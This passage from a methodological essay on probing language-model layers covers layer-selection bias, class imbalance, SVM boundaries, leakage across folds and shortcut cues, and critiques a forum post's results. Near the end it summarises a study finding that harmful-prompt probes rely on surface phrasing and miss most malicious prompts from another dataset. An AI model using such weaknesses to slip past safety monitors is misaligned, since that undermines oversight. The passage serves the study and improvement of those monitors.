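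Held-out selection gives a fair estimate of the best layer's accuracy. It is nested cross-validation again, with the layer tuned alongside settings such as C. For each test fold, the researcher chooses the layer with the best cross-validated score on the remaining items, retrains that layer's probe on all of those items, and scores it on the test fold.

The researcher should also report the layer chosen in each fold. If the layers across six folds are 9, 10, 10, 11, 10 and 9, the peak is fairly stable, though less stable than it looks, because any two folds share most of their training texts. If the layers are 4, 11, 22, 10, 25 and 6, there is no single peak to report.

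### Layer selection in two recent studies

Acharya and colleagues measured the selection bias in a large probing study of 16 models and eleven tasks about the letters in a word, with about 800 examples per task. They used three folds and chose the layer for each test fold by its accuracy on the other two. The highest score over the 12 layers was only 0.001 to 0.019 above the held-out score of the layers chosen this way, depending on the task, and the gap did not grow with model depth.

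This is reassuring for studies of a similar size. At 75% accuracy, 12 equally good layers with independent errors would give a bias of about 2.5 points on 800 texts, so the measured values are plausible. However, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their layer selection was not fully nested. The probe that scored the second fold had trained on the first and third, so the choice of layer for the first fold depended partly on that fold's labels. The true bias may therefore be slightly larger. It is likely to be much larger in a study with 120 texts and 80 layers.

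A small bias in the score also doesn't guarantee that the peak is located correctly. When a prompt asked for a letter of the word, the curves had an early bump at about 10% depth and a second rise in the later half of the network, which was much stronger in larger models. In small models, choosing the best layer on held-out data could therefore pick one of the first few layers. Acharya and colleagues dealt with this by also analysing the early and late layers separately. Bogdan's large model should be analysed the same way, because it has peaks around layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33, and a small change in either could move the maximum by more than ten layers.

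In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly, using its activation at the end of the prompt, before the first word of the answer. They tested seven models on 500 questions with five-fold cross-validation. For Pythia-410M, the best layer was, strangely, the embedding layer, where attention has not yet moved any information between tokens. If all prompts end with the same token, that token's embedding is identical for every question, and no probe on that layer could do better than chance.

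Roy and colleagues say the result may be an artefact of how they extracted the activations. Their layer numbering could also explain it. They place the best layers of the two 12-layer models at depths of 9% and 45%, which match 1/11 and 5/11, so their "layer 0" may be the output of the first transformer layer.

Noise is another plausible cause. Pythia-410M answered only about 100 of the questions correctly, which gives its AUROC of 0.631 a standard error of about 0.03. If all 24 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.06 too high. The best depth in the four Pythia models, from smallest to largest, was 45%, 0%, 47% and 25%, although the paper describes it as varying systematically with scale and architecture. The smallest model's AUROC at this position was 0.481, which is below chance, so its best layer doesn't mean much.

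### BERT's pipeline with 20 random seeds

Randomness in the probe's own training also affects which layer comes out best. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, took this into account when they re-examined the order of layers in BERT. They started with an earlier study of ten tasks by Jawahar and colleagues, who had concluded that surface information is at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. These are the layers with the highest scores:

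| Type of task | Peak layers (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Surface | 3, 4 |
| Syntactic | 6, 7, 9 |
| Semantic | 6, 7, 9, 9, 12 |

Surface tasks peak first, but the peak layers for syntactic and semantic tasks largely overlap. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a task's peak layer and its position in the supposed pipeline was 0.596, or 0.269 without the surface tasks. Accuracy on tense, which counts as semantic here, differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. If probes on the two layers classify 10% of texts differently, detecting a 0.3-point difference takes about 87,000 test texts.

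Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer and each token. They trained it with 20 random seeds and recorded results for 30 rounds of training per seed, which gave 600 results per task. Across these results, τ was 0.503 for the whole pipeline and only 0.134 for syntax and semantics. The seed alone could make a large difference. For detecting swapped words, the layer with the most weight varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. In one run for a different task, the weights did not settle until about the fifteenth round.

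The 600 results reduce the noise from training, but they come from the same ten tasks and the same texts, so they are not 600 independent tests of the pipeline. Early rounds, before the weights settle, may also weaken the correlation. Even so, the original peaks for syntax and semantics already overlapped, and averaging over seeds did not remove the overlap.

Niu and colleagues also criticized Tenney and colleagues, who had used two measures to place each task at a depth in BERT. The measure based on how much each added layer improved the score correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.933), while the one based on the mixing weights correlated weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). The largest improvement came within the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. Niu and colleagues call the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive at best. That seems right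 for syntax and semantics, but the early position of surface information held up in Niu and colleagues' tests.

### Do adjacent layers alternate?

Bogdan noticed that in the upper half of the 80-layer Llama model, the attention output alternated from layer to layer between representing a relation or analogy strongly and representing it weakly. He concluded that adjacent layers coordinate in some way.

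His first piece of evidence is an autocorrelation. For each test, he correlated each change in accuracy between neighbouring layers with the next change. The average correlation was −.33 in the large model and −.41 in the small one, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall.

But completely unrelated values also behave like this. Let the accuracy at layer l be m + eₗ, where m is constant and the errors eₗ are independent with variance σ². The difference between layers 1 and 2 is e₂ − e₁, and the next difference is e₃ − e₂. Each has a variance of 2σ². They share e₂, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ². The autocorrelation is therefore

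−σ² / 2σ² = −0.5.

In other words, a layer that happens to score high produces a rise before it and a fall after it. (Bogdan used a rank correlation, for which normally distributed noise gives about −0.48.)

The reported values are closer to zero than −0.5, and real changes between layers can explain why. If a third of the variance in the differences comes from lasting steps up or down that are unrelated to one another, the autocorrelation is −0.33. A regular alternation would instead push it below −0.5 and make differences two layers apart positively correlated, because each rise would be followed by another two layers later. Bogdan found correlations near zero at distances of two, three and four layers, as unrelated values would give. The autocorrelations are therefore no evidence of coordination.

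His second piece of evidence is stronger. In the upper half of the large model, the rises and falls tended to occur at the same layers in different tests. The average correlation between the seven tests was .31, against .06 in the small model. If the rises and falls were sampling noise that was independent between tests, the average would be about 0. With about 40 differences per test, the correlation between two unrelated series would typically differ from 0 by 0.2, but the average over 21 pairs of tests would differ by only about 0.04, so chance is an unlikely explanation for .31.

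Shared texts could account for some of the correlation. Three of the seven tests appear to be versions of others with filler added, so unusual texts could affect the same layers in both versions. These three also share their filler and the word at which Bogdan takes the activation. Six of the 21 pairs of tests therefore overlap, three between a test and its filler version and three among the filler versions. Even if all six correlated perfectly and the other 15 not at all, the average correlation would be .29, so shared texts are probably not the whole explanation.

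Differences in scale between layers might account for more. If the attention output is large at one layer and small at the next, a fixed C regularises the two probes differently, and every test would show the same zigzag. The paper mentions rescaling the activations only for the food-and-animal test. Another possible explanation is that the attention in some layers contributes less to these relations and analogies. This would be a real property of the model, but it would not require neighbouring layers to coordinate.

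The contrast with the small model is less certain than it looks from the two averages, because that model's upper half has only 14 layers, which makes each correlation noisy. A better test would split each dataset in half and calculate the zigzag separately in each half. If the zigzag appears at the same layers in both halves, the particular texts did not cause it, and if it also remains after standardising the activations, their scale did not cause it either.

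## Class balance and the choice of score

Bogdan averages probe accuracy over 20 properties, some of which may apply to far fewer of his 300 objects than others. A probe can score high accuracy on a rare property while missing every object that has it, so the best layer may depend on which score the researcher uses.

Here is an invented case in which 30 of 300 objects have the property:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
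|---|---|---|
| Positives found (of 30) | 0 | 18 |
| Negatives rejected (of 270) | 270 | 248 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 88.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 75.9% |

The probe at layer A always answers "no", which is correct for 90% of the objects. The probe at layer B has lower accuracy because it has 18 hits but 22 false alarms. Compared with always answering "no", each hit adds a correct answer and each false alarm removes one, so a probe exceeds 90% only if it has more hits than false alarms. That is hard when negatives outnumber positives nine to one. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies within the two classes, so a probe that always answers "no" scores only 50%. It is noisier than accuracy, though, because half of it depends on just the 30 positive objects. At layer B, its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, against 1.8 for accuracy.

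### Why an SVM leans towards the larger class

In six-fold cross-validation, the SVM trains on about 25 positives and 225 negatives in each fold. If C is very small, the penalty keeps w close to 0, and training can adjust little besides the intercept b. With b = −1, each negative has a hinge loss of 0 and each positive a loss of 2, for a total of 50. With b = 1, the total is 450, so the SVM settles near b = −1 and classifies every example as negative.

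A larger C solves this problem but not a second one, which comes from having many more dimensions than texts. In thousands of dimensions, the texts' deviations from their class mean tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another. If they were exactly perpendicular and equally long, an SVM with a large C would draw the same boundary as the difference-of-means classifier and assign a new text to the class whose training mean is closer.

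But a mean of 25 texts is noisier than a mean of 225. If the d coordinates vary independently with variance 1 within each class, the noise in a mean of n texts adds about d/n to its squared distance from any new text. For d = 3,072, it adds 123 for the positives and 14 for the negatives. All new texts therefore seem too far from the positives, and most new positives end up on the wrong side unless

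D² > d(1/n₊ − 1/n₋),

where D is the distance between the true class means, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative training texts. Here the right-hand side is 109, so D has to exceed about 10.5. With equal classes it is 0.

Real activations fit these assumptions only roughly, but the tendency also appears in real data. *Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (Blagus and Lusa, 2010) examines it in gene-expression measurements, which also have far more variables than samples. Blagus and Lusa trained six types of classifier, including a linear SVM, on 20 breast tumours with estrogen receptors and 5 without. The classifiers correctly classified over 90% of new tumours from the larger class but only about 20% to 60% from the smaller one. Their AUROC was still between 0.8 and 0.9, so they ranked the tumours fairly well, and the errors came mostly from a misplaced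 boundary. In simulations with no difference between the classes, the classifiers still assigned most samples to the larger class, so their accuracy rose with the imbalance of the test set.

The SVM was among the classifiers most sensitive to imbalance. The least sensitive was a variant of the difference of means that also divides by each variable's variance. This fits the formula, whose right-hand side is only 4.4 for 40 variables and classes of 8 and 72 samples, while D² was 20 in one of the simulations. The SVM may have looked worse than it usually would, because Blagus and Lusa set its class weights to the class proportions, which gives the larger class more weight wherever the classes overlap.

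They also found that selecting variables before training increases the lean toward the larger class. Sample means vary more in the smaller class, so the variables that appear to differ most between the classes are often those where the smaller class's sample mean is furthest from its true value. The same could happen in a probing study that selects the most promising activation coordinates before training the probe.

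### When class weights do nothing

A common remedy is to weight the hinge losses by class:

½‖w‖² + C Σ cᵧ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

where cᵧ is the weight of the text's class. Scikit-learn's "balanced" option divides the number of texts by twice the size of the class, which gives weights of 5 for the 25 positives and 0.56 for the 225 negatives. With a very small C this helps, because answering "no" to everything now costs as much as answering "yes" to everything.

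Class weights may have no effect when C is large. With 250 texts in 3,072 dimensions, a large C almost always leaves no margin violations in the training data. Every hinge loss is then 0, so multiplying it by 5 changes nothing, and the SVM draws the same boundary with the same lean. In the idealised case above, with D = 6, this happens whenever C is above about 0.0005, which is far below scikit-learn's default of 1.

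Oversampling, which copies positives until the classes are equal, fails for the same reason, since each copy only adds another loss of 0. Blagus and Lusa found that oversampling made almost no difference for most of their classifiers.

To check whether class weights affect the results, a researcher can fit the SVM with and without them and compare the held-out predictions. If the predictions are identical at every layer, the study has no effective correction for class imbalance, even if its methods section describes one. In logistic regression, the loss never reaches 0, so the weights always have some influence, but less as the penalty gets weaker.

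### Subsampling and moving the boundary

Two other remedies work even when the training texts are separable. Subsampling discards negatives until the classes are equal. Moving the boundary keeps all the texts and changes only the score at which the probe switches from "no" to "yes". The table shows what to expect from the difference-of-means classifier in the idealised case with D = 6:

| Training texts (positive, negative) | Boundary | Positives found | Negatives rejected | AUROC |
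|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 225 | as trained | 0.3% | 100% | 0.974 |
| 25, 225 | moved | 91% | 91% | 0.974 |
| 25, 25 | as trained | 86% | 86% | 0.935 |
| 125, 125 | as trained | 97% | 97% | 0.997 |

Moving the boundary raises balanced accuracy from 50% to 91% without changing the probe's direction. Subsampling raises it only to 86%, because the mean of the negatives is noisier with 25 texts than with 225. The last row has the same total number of texts as the first and shows how much accuracy is lost by having few positives, a loss that no remedy can fully recover.

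The researcher has to choose the new boundary from held-out scores. Each training text shifts its own class mean towards itself, and the shift is larger for the 25 positives than for the 225 negatives. This raises the positives' training scores more than it lowers the negatives', so a boundary halfway between them would repeat the original error. An inner round of cross-validation provides held-out scores, although the choice of boundary is noisy with only 25 positives.

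Repeated subsampling makes better use of the negatives than a single draw. Blagus and Lusa trained 101 classifiers, each on all samples of the smaller class and a new random draw from the larger one, and combined their predictions by vote. In a highly imbalanced simulation, accuracy in both classes was about 0.70 with a single draw and about 0.85 with voting. (They describe the training set both as 10% minority and as 4 samples against 76, which is 5%.) In the tumour data, voting improved accuracy less but made the results less variable.

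### What each score leaves out

| Score | What it ignores | Value for a probe that knows only that 10% of texts are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | which class the errors are in | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | how common the property is, and how close each error was | 50% |
| AUROC | where the boundary is, and whether the probabilities are realistic | 0.5 |
| Log loss | where the boundary is | 0.325 |

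AUROC can reverse the order of layers A and B again. In the first row of the previous table, a probe that answers "no" to almost everything has an AUROC of 0.974. If layer A's probe is like this, it ranks the objects very well but has a misplaced boundary. Layer B's AUROC would be about 0.88, assuming that the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. Layer B has the higher balanced accuracy because the misplaced boundary lowers layer A's. Balanced accuracy is the right score for someone who wants to use the probe as it stands, but not for someone asking which layer makes the property easier to read.

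AUROC is therefore a sensible main score for layer curves with imbalanced classes. Computing it within each test fold and averaging the results is best, since SVM scores from different folds may be on different scales. Each fold also needs its share of positives, because a fold with 5 positives and 45 negatives has only 225 positive-negative pairs to rank.

Log loss also depends on the probe's confidence, but computing it requires probabilities, which an SVM does not provide. Researchers can get them by fitting a logistic curve to held-out SVM scores. A few confident errors can dominate the result. A positive with a predicted probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total loss, compared with 0.105 for a negative with a predicted probability of 0.1. The baseline also changes with the class balance, from 0.325 with 10% positives to 0.693 with 50%, so comparing properties requires subtracting the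 probe's loss from the baseline. The difference estimates the usable information.

### Scores near the ceiling

When a probe is almost perfect, large differences in how well layers separate the classes barely affect its AUROC or accuracy. If the two classes' scores are normally distributed and their means are 1 standard deviation apart, AUROC is 0.760. Widening the gap to 1.5 standard deviations raises it to 0.856. Widening the gap from 4 to 6 standard deviations raises AUROC from 0.998 to just under 1. A layer with a gap of 6 separates the classes much better than a layer with a gap of 4, but on a few hundred texts both will probably score 1.000 or close to it.

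Easy tasks quickly reach the maximum AUROC of 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no probing datasets and trained probes on the last token of each text. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 1.000 at detecting whether a text contained "living room" or "credit card", but only 0.695 on a set of true-or-false common-sense questions. No other layer could beat layer 20 on the first two tasks, so they can't be used to tell which layer is best.

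A ceiling can also distort a comparison between properties. If an easy property reaches an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 3 and stays there, a rule that picks the first of the tied layers will place it early. Harder texts or fewer training texts lower the scores to a range where the layers differ. Log loss keeps improving as the gap between the classes grows, so it can distinguish layers with the same AUROC, although the size of the improvement also depends on the probe's penalty.

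### Imbalance in 113 probing datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the class balance to test whether sparse autoencoders help with difficult probing tasks. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, using the same share in training and test data. At each step, they compared a toolkit of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and an MLP, with the same toolkit plus probes on autoencoder features. From each toolkit, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data.

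The autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any class balance. The selection tended to pick them when the classes were extremely imbalanced, but this did not improve the test scores. A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B also showed no benefit.

The results from Kantamneni and colleagues are good evidence about autoencoder probes but only indirect evidence about layer curves. They chose layer 20 because it scored best on balanced data, then used it at every class balance without testing whether it would still be best with 5% positives. In Llama, layer 16 was only slightly better than the other layers on balanced data, so a change in balance might easily favour another layer. Because they scored the probes by AUROC, their results do not show how far the boundaries shifted towards the larger class. They published their code, so someone could repeat the imbalance test at every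 layer and record balanced accuracy too.

### Averaging over properties

A mean accuracy curve gives little weight to the positives of rare properties. If a property applies to 10% of objects, finding another 30% of the positives raises accuracy by only 3 percentage points. If it applies to 50%, the same improvement is worth 15 points. This can move the peak of the mean curve, as in this invented case with ten rare properties (10% positives) and ten common ones (50%):

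| | Layer 4 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare properties: positives found | 30% | 60% |
| Rare properties: negatives rejected | 97% | 97% |
| Common properties: correct in each class | 85% | 80% |
| Mean accuracy | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Mean balanced accuracy | 74.3% | 79.3% |

The probes detect twice as many positive examples of the rare properties at layer 10 as at layer 4, but mean accuracy peaks at layer 4 because the common properties are slightly easier to decode there.

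Bogdan's early peak for single objects comes from such a mean. He also plots each property's accuracy separately, but he does not report the accuracy a probe would get by always giving the more common answer. The forum post, *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, describes some accuracies as above chance without stating this baseline. If the properties are rare, even a high mean accuracy could be close to that baseline.

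Bogdan's labels come from norms that Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) describe in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*. They do not list how many concepts have each property, but their averages give a rough idea. When they counted only properties named by at least five of the 30 participants, a concept had on average about 11 properties that also occurred in at least two other concepts. The norms contain 598 such shared properties, so the average one applies to roughly 2% of concepts. Bogdan's 20 properties must be well above this average because he chose them from the most common, but they are unlikely to all be near 50%.

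The balance also depends on how many participants must name a property before it counts. The norms include every property named by at least two people, and Devereux and colleagues let researchers choose a higher cutoff. In their turtle example, 23 people wrote that it has a shell and only four that it has a tail, so the turtle is a positive example of having a tail at a cutoff of two but a negative one at five. Bogdan does not state his cutoff. The CSLB norms are public, so anyone can count the positives for each property at both cutoffs, though identifying his exact 20 properties and 300 objects may take some guesswork.

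Class imbalance alone cannot explain why scores for single objects peak at earlier layers than scores for relations, because the same 20 properties are averaged at every layer. It could contribute only if common and rare properties peak at different layers, or if the probe's tendency to predict "no" varies between layers. Rescoring the saved predictions with balanced accuracy and AUROC would test both possibilities without training new probes.

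### Equal balance first, then deliberate changes

To compare properties fairly, a researcher should give each the same number of texts and the same class balance:

1. Count the positives and negatives for every property, and set a minimum. If the rarest property has 30 positives, an equal balance allows only 60 texts per property, so it may be better to leave that property out or collect more texts for it.
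2. For each property, draw the same number of positives and negatives at random. Use the same texts and folds at every layer.
3. Train and score the probes, then repeat with new draws, perhaps 50 times, and average the layer curves.
4. Report AUROC and balanced accuracy, along with the share of positives found and the share of negatives rejected.
5. Vary the balance while keeping the total fixed. With a total of 120 texts, for example, use 60 positives, then 30, then 12.
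6. Compare the peak layers and the order of the properties at each balance.

The fixed total matters because subsampling a more imbalanced dataset leaves fewer texts. In Blagus and Lusa's simulations, accuracy after subsampling fell as the original imbalance grew, but only because the training set shrank.

If the peak layer changes with class balance under accuracy but not under AUROC, the likely cause is a misplaced decision boundary. If it also changes under AUROC, probes on some layers probably need more positive examples than probes on others to detect the property. Eger and colleagues' tests on sentence encoders suggest that sensitivity to class balance differs between properties, so a stable peak for one property does not guarantee a stable peak for another.

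## Which texts are in the sample and how they are split

The texts can also make a probe peak at a misleading layer. Suppose a researcher collects 100 sentences in the past tense and 100 in the present tense, and most of the past-tense ones contain "yesterday". A probe that detects this word scores well from the first layer on, whether or not the model has computed the tense. Balancing the classes and tuning C don't help, because the word predicts the label in this sample.

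### Words that give the label away

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed templates, with 144 training prompts and 48 held-out ones. None of the held-out adjectives occurred in training, yet accuracy was 1.000 on the word vectors, before the first layer, and never fell below about 0.96. "Glorious" has a word vector close to that of "wonderful", so a probe trained on one can classify the other from its word vector alone.

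Leung then added negation to the prompts and changed the label, so that "not wonderful" counts as negative and "not terrible" as positive. As with Bogdan's food-and-animal label, neither word alone predicts the answer. Accuracy was now 0.500 on the word vectors and rose to 1.000 by layer 8. A dip from 0.64 to 0.56 on the way may be noise, since the standard error with 64 test prompts is about 6 percentage points. Both labels could reasonably be called "sentiment", but a researcher would place sentiment at the very bottom of the model using the first dataset and at layer 8 of 26 using the second.

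Templates and sentence length can also reveal the label. If all ungrammatical sentences come from one template, or are a word longer than the others, a probe can classify sentences correctly without detecting the grammatical error.

There are three inexpensive checks for such cues:

- Train a bag-of-words classifier, which only knows how often each word occurs in a text, on the same texts and folds. Adding pairs of neighbouring words and the length of the text covers many templates. If this classifier reaches 95%, the probe's score can be high at every layer for the same reason.
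- Train the probe on the word vectors, averaged over the text. A linear probe on this average is itself a kind of bag-of-words classifier, but it can also generalise to similar words, as in Leung's first test.
- Use minimal pairs that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Both texts have the same word counts, so a bag-of-words classifier gets exactly one of them right and scores 50%.

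The second check can mislead if the probe reads only the last token, because that token's word vector contains nothing about "yesterday" at the start of the sentence. The curve then starts at chance and rises once attention has copied the word to the last token, which looks as if the model were computing the tense. Averaging the word vectors is therefore better for this check, even if the main analysis reads a single token.

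A cue in the data can be legitimate. The word "apple" is a good reason to call the text "An apple" edible, but an early peak may then only mean that the label depends on one word.

### Related texts in different folds

A random split can create a different kind of shortcut. Bogdan has sixty word pairs, each in both orders, and "A church and organ" has the same relatedness label as its reversal. If he had put the 120 texts into six folds at random, a test text's reversal would be in the training data 84% of the time, because the training data would contain 100 of the other 119 texts. A probe could then get the answer right by recognizing the pair, even if the activation contained nothing about whether churches and organs are related.

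This could move the peak. In a hypothetical model, the layer 6 activations for the two orders are very similar but contain no information about relatedness. The probe is right for the 84% of test examples whose reversal is in the training data and for half of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 92%. At layer 11, the activations for the two orders are no longer similar, but a probe can decode relatedness with 80% accuracy. With random folds, the peak is at layer 6. If both orders are kept in the same fold, accuracy at layer 6 drops to 50% and the peak moves to layer 11.

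The layers that gain most from recognition depend on which token the probe reads. If the probe uses the average over tokens, the gain starts before the first layer, because the average word vectors of the two orders are almost identical. A probe at the second item reads "organ" in one text and "church" in the other, and these activations can only become similar after attention has added information from the first item.

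When the same words could appear in both training and test data, the score at layer 2 was perfect, which Acharya and colleagues attributed to memorisation.

### Related texts with opposite labels

Near-duplicates with opposite labels have the reverse effect. Bogdan's hard analogies include these two texts, if every valid order has its own invalid partner:

- "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" (valid)
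- "Like a tree and a seed, an egg and a chicken" (invalid)

Both end in "chicken", so their word vectors at the fourth item are identical. If no word occurs in two analogies, these are the only two hard-analogy texts with that ending. If the folds are also random, then when one of the two is a test text, the other is in the training data about 84% of the time. With a large C, the SVM then gives the test text the same label as the training text, which is wrong. In the remaining 16% of cases, both are test texts and the SVM gets one of them right. Accuracy on the word vectors is therefore about 8%, far below chance. If every version of an analogy were in the same fold, it would be exactly 50%.

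Random folds lower scores most at the early layers, because attention makes the two activations more distinct in later ones. Suppose the true accuracies are 78% at layer 10 and 76% at layer 13. If random folds lower the score by 10 points at layer 10 but only 2 at layer 13, the measured scores are 68% and 74%, and the peak moves three layers later. This would make analogies look more abstract than they are, so it matters whether Bogdan kept the versions of each analogy in the same fold.

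His paper doesn't say. It states the folds for three of the experiments:

| Texts | Folds stated in the paper | Related texts that random folds would separate |
|---|---|---|
| One object | six ordinary folds | none, since each object has one text |
| Object and scene | six folds, grouped by object | texts with the same object |
| Word pair | not stated | the two orders of a pair (same label) |
| Food and animal | herbivores against carnivores | not applicable, the split is deliberate |
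| Analogy | not stated | valid and invalid versions (same and opposite labels) |

Bogdan clearly knew about the problem, because he grouped the object-scene texts, and he may have grouped the others too. A replication should still test both grouped and ungrouped folds. If grouping moves the peak for analogies earlier, the split caused part of the small gap between pairs and analogies.

### Grouped cross-validation

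Grouped cross-validation keeps related texts together:

1. Decide which texts belong together, such as both orders of a word pair, all valid and invalid versions of an analogy, or all paraphrases of a sentence.
2. Look for words that link the groups. If "church" occurs in two word pairs, either merge the pairs into one group or replace one of them.
3. Assign whole groups to folds, with a similar share of positives in each, and use the same folds at every layer.
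4. Keep the groups together in the inner folds too. Otherwise leakage will influence the choice of C or of the best layer.
5. Repeat the analysis once with random folds. A large difference between the two curves at a layer shows how much that layer's score depends on related texts.

Some texts belong to two groups, one defined by the object and one by the scene. Bogdan kept each object in one fold, but he used 114 scenes for 342 pairs, so a scene such as "farm" can occur in both training and test data. A probe could then learn that farms tend to get high ratings. The overlap does no harm if each scene appears equally often with likely and unlikely objects, but Bogdan doesn't report whether the scenes are balanced this way.

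To be safe, a researcher can also remove every training text whose scene appears in the test fold. A fold of 19 objects has 57 texts, which may involve 57 different scenes. If each scene occurs three times in the sample, the researcher would lose up to 114 of the 285 training texts.

Grouping by individual items also leaves similar items in different folds. A probe trained on apples and pears will probably classify a plum as edible, but the same result would show more if the probe had been trained only on meat. If the categories are large enough, one can hold out a whole category. If a probe trained on fruit works on meat at layer 8 but not at layer 3, this is better evidence of an abstract representation than a small difference in ordinary accuracy.

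### Common and rare uses of the same words

Even with clean folds, the mix of easy and hard cases can determine which layer scores highest. The clearest measurements come from BERT models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, trained part-of-speech probes on seven BERT models, each for a different language, using 1,000 sentences per language. They then scored the probes separately on words used as their most frequent part of speech and words used as a rarer one, such as "book" as a verb.

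| Language of the model | Peak layer (of 12), most frequent use | Peak layer, rarer use |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 6 |
| German | 6 | 11 |
| English | 4 | 7 |
| Finnish | 3 | 4 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 5 |
| Swedish | 3 | 5 |
| Turkish | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3.6 | 6.1 |

Both columns use the same probe and property, and only the test words differ. This alone moves the average peak by 2.6 layers, or 21% of the model's depth. A sensible explanation is that a word's usual part of speech is available from its word vector, while a rarer one has to be worked out from the context. A sample with more rare uses would therefore place "part of speech" deeper in the model.

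For comparison, Kunz and Kuhlmann also probed two properties, the position of a word's syntactic parent and the position of its grandparent (the parent's parent). The average peaks were 6.1 and 6.7. Changing which words were used for one property therefore moved the peak more than four times as far as switching between the two properties.

The rarer uses come later only if we look at the layer with the highest accuracy. When Kunz and Kuhlmann looked instead for the layer that improved most over the one before it, the order reversed, with an average of layer 1.3 for the rarer uses and layer 2.3 for the most frequent ones. Accuracy on the most frequent uses starts high and can't rise much, while accuracy on the rarer ones improves sharply as soon as context becomes available. The largest improvements for parents and grandparents came at the same depth on average. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude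 that the patterns are not robust across the seven models, which differ in their training data as well as their language.

In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) chose test examples that were harder than the training examples to find out whether a probe decodes linguistic knowledge or only learns the task from shallow features. One can easily adapt this to layer curves by training the probe on words in their most frequent use, testing it on rarer uses, and comparing the result with the curve from a random split. Performance should drop most at layers where the probe relied on a shortcut.

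### Unfamiliar data and deep layers

Vision models provide more recent evidence that the best depth depends on the data. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes at every layer of an image transformer with 86 million parameters, using 11 image datasets. The deep layers did well on flowers, which the model handles well. On datasets further from the model's original training images, the deep layers got worse and an intermediate layer was best. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on each dataset, the last layers were best again.

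Odonnat and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning the new images differ from those the model was trained on. They could not measure the shift directly, so they ordered the datasets by the fine-tuned model's accuracy. A dataset can also score low because its images are hard to classify, so the ordering reflects difficulty as well as shift. The second comparison is also confounded, because fine-tuning changes the model's layers as well as making the data familiar.

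A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, has a better controlled test. The probes trained on clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the test images had one of five kinds of corruption, such as motion blur, at three strengths. The classes and the training images stayed the same. Averaged over 15 vision models, the best depth moved earlier as the corruption got stronger. (Here "best" refers to the best combination of layer and component within it.)

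The follow-up did not repeat the corruption test on its language models, so we don't know whether unusual texts have the same effect there. Such an effect would be a concern for any study that tests one property on ordinary sentences and another on artificial ones. "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is a stranger text than "An apple". If language models behaved like the vision models, this strangeness would move the best layer for analogies earlier, so it can't explain why Bogdan found a late peak for them.

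### Malicious prompts at three depths

A language-model study shows how little a high score at several layers can mean. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained SVMs to distinguish malicious from harmless prompts, using the activation at the last token. Their training data combined harmless prompts from one dataset (Alpaca) with malicious prompts from another (BeaverTailsEval). They then tested the probes on held-out prompts from the same two datasets and on AdvBench, a third dataset that contains only malicious prompts. The table gives the accuracy on the familiar datasets, followed by the accuracy on AdvBench:

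| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 94.2%, 24.0% | 99.7%, 38.4% | 99.6%, 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9%, 23.3% | 99.6%, 31.7% | 99.5%, 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1%, 32.5% | 99.9%, 46.0% | 99.6%, 43.4% |

Probes on every layer seem excellent on familiar data but miss most of the malicious prompts in AdvBench. The ranking of layers also changes with the data. In Llama, the middle layer is 0.1 points ahead of the last layer on familiar data but 10 points behind it on AdvBench.

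Other tests indicate that the probes relied heavily on phrasing. A naive Bayes classifier that used only words and short word sequences reached accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00 on various combinations of datasets, mostly above 0.95. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the form of each sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The last-layer probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless texts as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless texts from AdvBench and HarmBench (another set of malicious prompts), the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. A logistic regression and an MLP made similar mistakes.

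However, the AdvBench scores make the failure look slightly worse than it is. Because every AdvBench prompt is malicious, accuracy there is just the share of prompts flagged, and a misplaced decision boundary can lower it a lot. On Dolly, a new set of harmless prompts, the last-layer probes wrongly flagged only 14% to 16%. They flagged malicious prompts two to three times as often, for a balanced accuracy of about 59% to 64%. This is still far below the 99% on familiar data, but an AUROC for each layer would better show how well the probes still separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

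Studies of layer hierarchies should test at least one curve on texts from another source, because a peak that appears only on the original datasets may show where the model represents the phrasing of those texts.

### The same moral question with and without a loaded word

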